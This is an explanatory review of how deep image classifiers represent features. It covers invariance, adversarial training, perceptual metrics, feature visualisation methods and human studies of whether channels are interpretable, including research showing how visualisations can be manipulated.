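The explanation uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an image x and its category y, a reversible network satisfies

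I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The image's information about its category is the information in the scores plus whatever the ignored numbers, z_n, add. Training with cross-entropy, the standard objective, increases only the information in the scores. Suppose every zebra in the training photographs has both stripes and a horse's body. Scores based on stripes alone would identify all of them, so training need not make the scores depend on body shape too. Body shape can stay in z_n, and replacing it with the shape of a bus would leave the scores unchanged.

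Jacobsen and colleagues checked this on an artificial problem where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. They trained a network to tell which of two spheres, with radii of 1 and 10, a point in 100 dimensions lay on, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy. Yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained on the numbers the first one ignored (z_n), did not fail in the same way, so the missing information was in z_n.

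They propose training the network against such a second classifier to remove all information about the category from z_n. They prove that the scores would then contain all the image's information about its category. The proof also covers altered images, as long as the alteration doesn't make z_n informative again and meets a further technical condition.

### What adversarial training changes

Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss L, a measure of its classification error. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst small change δ to each image:

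min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ denotes the weights and ε the largest change allowed. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training of AlexNet and ResNet-50 made deep metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. Other networks also classified the metamers more accurately, which suggests that adversarial training had removed some of each network's peculiarities.

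Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already seen a similar difference in pictures. They used ResNet-50's penultimate layer, whose activations R(x) feed the category scores. Starting from a photograph x₁ instead of noise, they searched for a change δ that brings R(x₁ + δ) as close as possible to R(x₂), the activations of a second photograph.

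The search used no natural-image prior. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the resulting image matched x₂ in the penultimate layer but often still looked like x₁. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it looked like x₂, although not in every detail, both for different starting photographs and for noise. This also held for photographs from categories that were not in the training set, so the resemblance was not limited to objects the network had been trained to recognize.

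Engstrom and colleagues then limited the size of δ. Small changes to the pixels could bring the ordinary network's activations close to the target, but the adversarially trained network's activations came close only when the limit was far larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training guarantees nothing beyond ε of a training photograph, yet its effect on the features evidently extends much further. Even under a tight limit, where the adversarially trained network's match was poor, some conspicuous features of x₂ appeared in the image.

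Their explanation is that adversarial training works as a prior on what the network learns, much as convolution builds in insensitivity to position. People ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that must ignore them too is pushed towards features that people use. Adversarial training also removes many shortcuts from the search for a matching image. In an ordinary network, faint patterns can change the deep activations a lot, so the search never needs to reproduce the target image.

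This account doesn't predict how often people will recognise a particular network's metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to adversarial perturbations and recognition of final-layer metamers (0.31, p = 0.10). They also found that the AlexNet with reduced aliasing was about as resistant as one with fixed Gabor filters and noise at the front, but people recognised the reduced-aliasing network's metamers much more often.

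Training a network to resist changes of a limited size can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more easily fooled than ordinary ones by changes that alter an image's true category but not the network's answer. This is plausible because adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a photograph, so if the object itself can change within that distance, the network learns to ignore the change.

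### Why feature distances still predict similarity

Even so, one of the most widely used measures of visual similarity is built from deep features. Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), along with a large collection of human judgements about distorted image patches. On that collection, distances between network features matched people's judgements far better than earlier measures such as PSNR, a rescaled pixel distance. This was true for several architectures and for networks trained with or without labels.

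The formula, as *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives it, is

D(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_(h,w) ‖w_l ⊙ (F_l,hw(x) − F_l,hw(x₀))‖²

F_l,hw is the list of all channels' activations at one position of layer l, scaled to length one. The weights w_l, fitted to the human judgements, make some channels count more than others. The formula averages the squared differences over each layer's H_l × W_l grid, then adds these averages across layers.

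With VGG-16, LPIPS uses the last convolution before each of the five pooling steps, according to *AEROBLADE* (2024). By the recursion in the first section, the receptive fields of these layers are 5, 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels wide. LPIPS therefore combines edge detectors with features nearly as wide as the image, so its success can't be credited to the deepest layer alone. A late-layer metamer generally differs from the photograph in its earlier-layer activations, and LPIPS would count those differences.

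Better classifiers don't necessarily give better perceptual distances either. The 2018 work found that networks that were better at classification also tended to be better at predicting human judgements, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that the two can be negatively correlated. It also questions whether deep features are needed, and proposes a measure based on linear prediction. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) found that LPIPS did best on the kinds of judgement it was trained on, but that carefully selected features from an ordinary classifier sometimes beat it on new distortions.

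The two sets of results can both be true mainly because they test different images. The LPIPS judgements concern distorted versions of a photograph, and nobody chose the distortions to exploit the network. A metamer search starts from noise, follows the network's gradients, and can end anywhere in the space of images. A measure can rank blurred and noisy copies of a photograph sensibly and still assign a near-zero distance between the photograph and an image that no ordinary distortion would produce.

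Feature distances can be unreliable even when an image stays close to the original photograph. Engstrom and colleagues made a small change to a photograph's pixels that moved an ordinary network's deep activations close to those of an unrelated photograph. They used a single layer, not LPIPS, but the result suggests that reliability depends as much on how the change was chosen as on its size.

### Matching activations or matching correlations

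The result of a search also depends on what it matches within a layer. Metamers match every activation at its own position. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), whose method *MAME* (2025) describes as a forerunner of work on model metamers, matched a summary called the Gram matrix. For channels i and j it contains

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

where F_i(p) is channel i's activation at position p. Apart from scaling, and from the fact that the averages aren't subtracted, these are the correlations between channels.

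If a grid has two positions, and channel 1 has activations (2, 0) and channel 2 has (3, 0), then the Gram matrix entry for the two channels is G₁₂ = 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6. G₁₂ stays at 6 if both patterns move to the second position, but falls to 0 if only channel 2's pattern moves. The matrix records which features occur together but not where, which is a fair description of a texture. An image synthesised to match the Gram matrices of a photograph of pebbles shows pebbles in different places.

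For textures, Gatys and colleagues matched Gram matrices in VGG-19's first convolutional layer and its first four pooling layers. In their 2016 work on style transfer, they optimised an image to match a photograph's activations in conv4_2, which preserved the arrangement of the scene, and a painting's Gram matrices in conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, which supplied colours and brushwork. Depth alone doesn't explain why matching activations keeps the arrangement while matching Gram matrices loses it, because conv5_1 is deeper than conv4_2.

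## How are images synthesised to excite a feature, and what changes with depth?

In activation maximisation, researchers choose a unit, a channel or a whole layer and search for an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. Much of the literature calls this feature visualisation. Unlike the searches in the last two sections, which try to match the activations that a particular photograph produced, it needs no photograph.

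### Gradient ascent on the image

As in inversion, the search usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. At each step, the algorithm moves the image x a little along the gradient of the chosen activation a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size, and a search takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

The first layer of InceptionV1, conv2d0, is the simplest case. Before the ReLU, a unit's value is a weighted sum over a 7 × 7 patch, so its gradient is the filter w, whatever the image contains. After t steps with step size η, the patch equals the starting noise plus tηw, so the filter gradually becomes visible. Pixels outside the patch don't change. In deeper layers, the gradient changes during the search as ReLUs switch on and off, so different starting images can lead to different results.

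The search also needs a limit on pixel values. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that in a network without normalisation layers, activations rise in proportion to the range of the pixel values. Without a limit, the search could increase the activation by raising the contrast instead of finding a better pattern.

### What to maximise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe five objectives.

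| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One activation | The preferred pattern at one position |
| Channel | A channel's activations at all positions | The preferred pattern, usually repeated across the image |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in a layer | An exaggerated version of what the layer already responds to |
| Class score | The category's score before the softmax | Evidence for the category |
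| Class probability | The category's probability after the softmax | Evidence for the category or against the others |

DeepDream, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, often starts from a photograph and changes it to increase the squared activations, a², in a layer. Suppose a cloud produces an activation of 3 in a dog-face channel and 1 in a wheel channel. The gradient of a² is 2a · ∂a/∂x, so the dog-face channel has three times the weight of the wheel channel, and the cloud becomes more dog-like. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, shows a photograph of meatballs that DeepDream has turned into dog heads. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to produce dogs, while those trained on Places, a collection of scenes, tend to produce arches and windows. The resulting image therefore depends heavily on the training data as well as on the layer.

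The softmax is the function that turns the scores s into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

A category's softmax probability can rise because the scores of other categories fall, even if the evidence for that category is no stronger. For example, if there are only two categories and both have a score of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second score to 0 raises the first category's probability to 0.88. Maximising the score instead of the probability avoids this problem, and Olah and colleagues found that it gave better images. They aren't sure that this is the reason, because the softmax may also make the optimisation harder.

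### Why plain ascent produces noise

An image optimised without restrictions consists mostly of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the network. Olah and colleagues report that adjusting the step size doesn't prevent this. A long optimisation usually also shows some of the real feature, but the noise dominates.

Stride is probably part of the cause, as it is for the periodic patterns in a plain gradient. For example, a filter of width three that sums its inputs, applied with a stride of two, fits at three positions on a one-dimensional image of seven pixels. The gradient of the total output is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), because two windows cover the third and fifth pixels. The filter measures only brightness, but gradient ascent brightens those two pixels twice as fast as their neighbours, which creates stripes. Every layer with a stride can add such a pattern, and so can pooling.

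Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of their AlexNet-like networks, the five edge filters for the broadest patterns averaged an activation of 90 on photographs, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need much larger weights on the fine filters. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would favour fine detail.

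### Blur, jitter and other remedies

One group of remedies edits the image during the search. Yosinski and colleagues tried four such edits. Decay shrinks every pixel value slightly, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. Gaussian blur removes fine patterns. The other two clip unimportant pixels, setting them to zero so that the background doesn't fill with faint patterns. One clips the pixels with the smallest values, and the other clips those that contribute least to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

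They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave different styles of picture. The combination they considered best used a decay of 0.0001 and a blur of width 1 every four steps, with no clipping. Some of the others showed finer texture or isolated the important regions better, so they recommend looking at all four.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, for inversion. It has much the same effect as blur, and both also suppress real edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but preserves the boundaries between them, reduces this problem slightly.

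Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step. In the seven-pixel example, a one-pixel shift moves the double-counted positions, so the stripes average out over many steps. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised AlexNet's "tree frog" score, jitter produced larger and crisper structures. Small random rotations and changes of scale work similarly, because a pattern must still excite the feature after each change.

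Fourier parameterisation changes the route the search takes. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine texture. Olah and colleagues search over rescaled wave coefficients z instead of pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ converts waves back to pixels. The factors w are larger for broad waves, which are stronger in photographs. Suppose w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. A plain gradient step then changes the broad wave 100 times as much, because w multiplies both the gradient and the resulting change to the image. The method also separates colours that usually vary together.

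Rescaling doesn't change which image excites the feature most. In practice it produces better-looking images sooner, but it isn't clear whether the search would reach the same images without it, given enough time. Olah and colleagues found evidence on both sides.

Learned image generators impose the strongest prior. A generator is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. This gives the most photographic results, but it has the same problem as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders. The picture might show a complete dog even though the classifier's channel responds only to the fur, because the generator supplied the rest.

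### One recipe at three depths

Suppose we search for images that excite an early, a middle and a deep channel of InceptionV1, starting each search from the same noise image. Olah and colleagues specify 2,560 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier space with separated colours. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

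At conv2d0, the synthesised image's appearance follows from the filter. An edge channel should produce stripes at the filter's angle, because every active position adds another copy of the filter. The receptive field is only 7 pixels wide, so distant parts of the image don't directly influence each other. The starting noise should affect where the stripes fall but not what they look like.

Published pictures of features in the middle and deep layers use this recipe, although the article doesn't state that they share a starting image. By the recursion in the first section, mixed4a has a receptive field 171 pixels wide. The picture for its channel 143 contains eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. Mixed5a has a field 587 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image, and its channel 9 responds to balls. At this depth, a single unit can influence the arrangement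 of an entire object, but many different arrangements may excite it.

In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues made a more systematic comparison of all eight layers of a network nearly identical to AlexNet, using their best settings. They ran four searches per channel, each starting from different noise. In deeper layers, the images were more complex and the four versions differed more from one another. This variation increased most between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. They interpret the increasing variation as increasing invariance. However, they chose the published examples by hand, and searches in deeper layers may also vary more because they get stuck at different local optima.

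### Several patterns for one channel

A single picture shows only one way to excite a channel. To find others, Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and add a term that rewards differences between them:

C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

G_a is the Gram matrix of image a, as in texture synthesis, written as one long list. Each fraction is 1 if two images have the same combinations of features and 0 if they have none in common. Four images with the same texture would give C = −12, even if it appeared in a different place in each. The search maximises C together with the activation, so it has to find patterns that differ in more than position.

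This changed the interpretation of channel 143 in mixed4a. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond to fur texture more than to the top of a dog's head. This was broadly confirmed by photographs that activated the channel, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another mixed4a channel, number 97, produced four different curved patterns.

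Deeper channels gave more striking differences. Channel 9 in mixed5a produced several kinds of ball, which fit a single description, but channel 55 in mixed4e produced cats, foxes and cars, which don't. This suggests that a channel isn't always the right unit to describe, which agrees with Gorton's later discovery of curve features that no single channel represents.

The diversity term pushes the images to differ, which can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. It also doesn't necessarily separate the patterns as a person would. The images for channel 9, for example, don't show footballs, golf balls and tennis balls separately. The photographs that excite a channel most can also miss some of the patterns it responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a conv5 channel whose nine strongest photographs all showed dog faces, but the channel also responded to flowers, which were partly visible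 in the synthesised images.

### Stronger priors for deeper networks

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argue that the Fourier method fails on newer, deeper networks no matter how many random transformations one adds. They made pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet categories with a vision transformer and measured the strength of each frequency. The high frequencies, which carry fine detail, were much stronger than in photographs, a problem they did not see with LeNet (an early digit classifier) or VGG. A transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth, so this comparison alone doesn't show that depth is the cause. But the method also gave poor pictures for a 50-layer ResNet.

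Their alternative, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude, or strength, from its phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall. It fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), where r is the average of |F(photograph)|

F converts an image into waves, and the average is over ImageNet photographs. Fine detail can therefore never be stronger overall than in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues left the phase free because people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognise objects. The search takes 256 steps and uses only two transformations, random cropping and added noise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also argues for MACO on the grounds that earlier methods relied on tricks and were hard to scale to deeper networks.

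The table compares MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels that uses blur and similar techniques, all on the ResNet. Plausibility distance uses the network's intermediate layers to compare each picture with photographs of its category. FID (Fréchet inception distance) uses another network's features to compare the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs. Lower is better for both. The last row gives the lowest and highest accuracy of six other classifiers on the pictures.

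| Measure | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |
| Accuracy of other classifiers (%) | 82–97 | 20–64 | not reported |

The first two measures give higher scores to images that resemble photographs, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance. MACO's advantage over the Fourier method on FID is also small. The accuracy of the other classifiers is better evidence, because it suggests that MACO's images contain features that many networks use, and fewer of the peculiarities that made one network's metamers unrecognisable to others.

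Making pictures more realistic can also reduce how strongly they excite the target. In a test on another vision transformer, Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and then the noise from MACO. The class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like photographs on both measures. MACO's fixed set of magnitudes also rules out some patterns altogether, such as regular stripes across a whole image, which concentrate their energy in a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture doesn't necessarily explain the network, and that showing a misleading feature the network has learned might require an unnatural image.

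### Changing the picture without changing the classifier

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They demonstrated this problem by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1 that made a feather unit's picture look like a donut unit's.

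The circuit includes a separate classifier that outputs E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for an image from a visualisation search. It had little trouble telling them apart, with 99.49 per cent accuracy on images it hadn't seen. If F is the feather unit's activation, D the donut unit's and k a large constant, the new unit A computes

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k = 100. If a photograph of feathers gives the feather unit an activation of F = 8 and the donut unit an activation of D = 1, then B is 0 and C is 8, so A behaves like the feather unit. During a search for an image that excites A, E is 0. If F = 2 and D = 5 at that point, then B is 5 and C is 0, so the search follows the gradient of the donut unit.

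Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit to a network so that the synthesised image for each unit in the last layer was another unit's. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change to the circuit, they could also make a unit's image show the Mona Lisa.

Another manipulation doesn't need the extra classifier. It relies on synthesised images usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stayed at zero for photographs but became active at these higher activations. All 512 channels in one layer then had nearly identical synthesised images, and accuracy didn't change. The same approach also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where photographs and synthesised images produced more similar activations. Accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points in that case.

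Both manipulations require someone to alter the network. This is a serious concern if an outside auditor relies on these pictures, but it is little reason to doubt pictures of a network that nobody has tampered with. Someone who knows how a manipulation works could adapt the visualisation method to counter it, for instance by stopping the search at a lower activation. Geirhos and colleagues expect that a new manipulation would follow, as has happened with adversarial attacks and defences.

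### Do synthetic and natural images take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered InceptionV1 by synthesising ten images for each of ten randomly chosen categories, using the method of Olah and colleagues. If a synthesised cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do as they pass through the network. The researchers measured this similarity in each layer as the rank correlation between two images' activations, then rescaled it so that 1 was the average for two photographs of the same category and 0 the average for photographs of different categories.

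The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

The low scores in early layers are the least worrying. Two photographs of cats may share few edges at the same positions, so the gap between the two baselines can be small, and the team left out a few layers where it was below 0.01. A visualisation can also reasonably differ from a photograph in its low-level features. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because those layers are supposed to represent parts of objects.

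Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether any unusual image would fail, using two other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains no ImageNet categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO category were much more similar to each other than the synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs, so an ordinary change of subject doesn't explain the result. The test covered only class scores and one visualisation method, so it doesn't show how MACO, or pictures of channels in the middle layers, would perform.

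Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is accurate either. If a unit responds only to grass, but its picture shows a realistic cow on grass, the network might process the picture as it processes natural images, even though the picture is misleading about what the unit responds to.

### What a maximum can't determine

The theoretical part of the paper is about how much one can learn about a function from the inputs that produce its highest and lowest outputs. Suppose a unit takes one number between 0 and 1, and its output rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. It could jump almost to 1 immediately or stay near 0 until the end. The two functions have the same minimum and maximum, but at an input of 0.5 one gives nearly 1 and the other nearly 0. The safest prediction for the output there is 0.5, which one could make without knowing where the extremes are.

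Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading visualisations can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than guessing halfway between the maximum and minimum activation. This holds even for networks trained to minimise their average error. They also prove that no method can reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the types of function they studied, full prediction is possible only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input.

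Even a linear filter with many inputs doesn't qualify. If every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the input that excites the filter most has 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size. The theorem concerns only this end point of the search. The early steps of gradient ascent on a conv2d0 unit show more, because they add a scaled copy of the filter to the image, which keeps the weights in the right proportions.

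It is also a worst-case result. For any network that a picture describes well, there is another for which the same picture would be misleading, but the proof doesn't show how often training produces the misleading kind. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. Their counterexamples are simple functions, so training could plausibly produce them. But people can sometimes predict activations from these pictures better than chance, as the next section describes.

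Olah and colleagues compared the synthesised images with photographs throughout and never claimed that the images were enough by themselves. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using both, although they note that someone with access to the network can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. They advise using visualisations to suggest what a feature might be, not to confirm it.

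## Are deep features harder for people to understand?

Experiments on individual channels give little support for the idea that deep features are harder to understand than early ones. People often assume they are because deep feature maps look less like the photograph. But the answer depends on what "understand" means. It could mean that a channel matches a concept people have a word for, such as "dog" or "striped". It could mean that a person who has seen examples can predict which new images will activate the channel. Or it could mean that researchers know how the network computes the channel and what later layers use it for. A channel can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, researchers can read an edge filter in conv1 directly from its weights, but it may have no everyday name.

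### Matching channels to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search for named concepts. They assembled an image collection called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

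For each channel, the method collects the activations at every position in every image and sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5 per cent exceed. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If the channel detects dogs, most of the marked pixels should fall on dogs. The score for each concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

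M is the set of marked pixels in an image, and L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The numerator is the number of pixels in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one, each summed over all images with labels of that type. A channel counts as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest IoU.

Suppose there are only two photographs. In the first, a dog covers 2,000 pixels and the channel marks 600, of which 400 are on the dog. The union is 2,000 + 600 − 400 = 2,200 pixels. In the second, a dog covers 1,000 pixels and the channel marks 200 pixels of grass, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 1,200. Across both photographs, the IoU is 400/3,400, or about 0.12. The channel easily qualifies as a dog detector, even though half of the pixels it marked were not on a dog.

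The 0.5 per cent threshold also limits how high a score can be. If Broden's eleven colours were equally common, each would cover about 9 per cent of all pixels. A channel that marked only blue pixels would then have an IoU of roughly 0.5/9.1 = 0.055, just above the cut-off. For a colour that covered more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, even a perfect detector would score below the cut-off. The method can therefore miss good detectors of common colours, and such detectors are more typical of early layers.

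The list of concepts matters even more. It has no category for edges or curves, so a channel that detects them gets either a low score or the label of something that contains them. In conv4 of an AlexNet trained on scenes, the method labelled one channel "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". In InceptionV1, the best match for one mixed3b channel was "cat", although the channel appears to respond to whiskers that point left.

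### More channels with names in deeper layers

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the automatic labels with descriptions written by people, who looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Other people then judged whether each description was valid, and the table shows how many channels passed.

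| Layer | Channels with a valid description | Share (%) | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

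The share was highest in conv5, which contradicts the claim that interpretability falls with depth. For the channels in the table, people also agreed most often with the written descriptions in conv5, at 91 per cent, against 76 to 83 per cent in the other layers. Approval of the automatic labels rose more, from 37 per cent in conv1 to 71 per cent in conv5.

However, this test partly measures how easy a feature is to name. In conv1, 39 of the 96 channels had no valid description, probably because people have a word for dogs but not for a blue-yellow edge at a particular angle.

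The automatic method also found mostly colours and textures in AlexNet's first two layers and more objects and parts in conv5. In VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 trained on scenes, object and scene detectors became more common with depth. But depth alone doesn't produce them. AlexNets trained without labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles or colouring grey photographs, had many texture detectors in conv5 and relatively few object detectors.

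Deeper architectures also had more distinct concepts in their last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But these layers have different numbers of channels, and VGG had the most concepts per channel, so the ranking is weak evidence that deeper networks have clearer features.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

A person can recognise a feature without having a name for it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested recognition with a forced-choice task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

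In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels from InceptionV1. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs, 82 per cent when the examples were images synthesised by the method of Olah and colleagues, and close to chance without any examples. They also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthesised images.

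A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, found no significant difference between experts and other people. Accuracy was 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthesised images. With only one strongly activating example, these figures fell to 73 and about 65 per cent. The new images were always photographs, which may favour photographs as examples, but the aim was to predict how the network handles natural images.

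Borowski and colleagues found that most layers were about equally easy for people to understand. Only mixed3a and mixed5b, the shallowest and deepest layers they tested, seemed slightly harder. Contrary to their expectation, shallower layers were not easier with synthesised images. One mixed3a channel responded to stripes in one direction and not the other, which was clear from the photographs but surprisingly unclear from the synthesised images. The most difficult channels had varied examples or depended on small details such as eyes. The experiment collected only ten answers per channel for each type of example, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

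### Larger networks and harder photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task on nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two others used CLIP training, which matches images with captions, on 400 million examples. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, participants were about 80 per cent accurate for every network, and no network did better than GoogLeNet.

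Zimmermann and colleagues averaged accuracy over the tested channels in each layer and compared it with the layer's relative position in the network. Most of the networks showed no substantial correlation. In the two CLIP networks (a ResNet and a vision transformer), however, deeper layers were clearly easier to understand. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker correlations.

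Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. But the CLIP networks were also trained on a different task, learning from captions, which might favour features that people can name regardless of dataset size.

Neither study tested the first layers. Borowski and colleagues started at mixed3a, and Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first convolutions, so the results don't rule out a difference between simple edge filters and the features in later layers.

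The task is also easy by design, because the new photographs come from the extremes of a channel's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a harder version on channels from two ResNet-50s, one trained with CLIP, using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the strongest. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. Channels that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one. Participants could recognise what activated a channel most, but this did not give them a good understanding of how it behaved in general.

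This might be unfair if moderately strong activations came from a different kind of image than the strongest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely. A gradual change is still possible, as in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

### Programs that replace the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann and collaborators replaced the participants with a measure of how similar images look to people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measure's scores correlated with the human results. Differences between networks came mainly from a minority of channels that were very hard to interpret.

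*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate scores for how clearly a feature's examples share a theme and for whether they have several distinct meanings. It computes both scores by converting the examples into another model's features. This makes it possible to score a whole network, but the scores depend on which similarities the other model represents.

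### A problem with the forced choice

Participants can sometimes choose correctly without understanding what activates a channel. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the other must be the answer. Colin and colleagues tested for this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the channel's range, which contain little information about it. If participants relied on understanding the channel, their accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent.

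The baseline was 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50, with 62 participants, and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, with 46. In the original experiment, the ResNet had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. The ResNet was therefore 23 points above its baseline and the transformer more than 26, so the transformer ranks ahead once the baselines are subtracted.

Baselines could also differ between layers. For instance, weakly activating examples might be easier to recognise as a group in deep layers if they show a particular kind of object. Interpretability could then rise or fall across layers even if the scores stayed flat. Colin and colleagues compared baselines between networks, not between layers, so the size of any such effect is unclear.

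Their own study avoids the problem by showing only one new image and asking people to click where a feature is active. The score compares the activation at that point with the rest of the heatmap. It is 0.5 if the activation equals the map's average and 1 at the maximum. For points above the average, the formula is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

where p is the fraction of pixels with activations no higher than the one at the click, and p_μ is the same fraction for the average activation. If the average is at the 80th percentile and a person clicks at the 95th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875. Without this adjustment, scores for features with small active regions wouldn't be comparable with scores for features that are active over much of the image.

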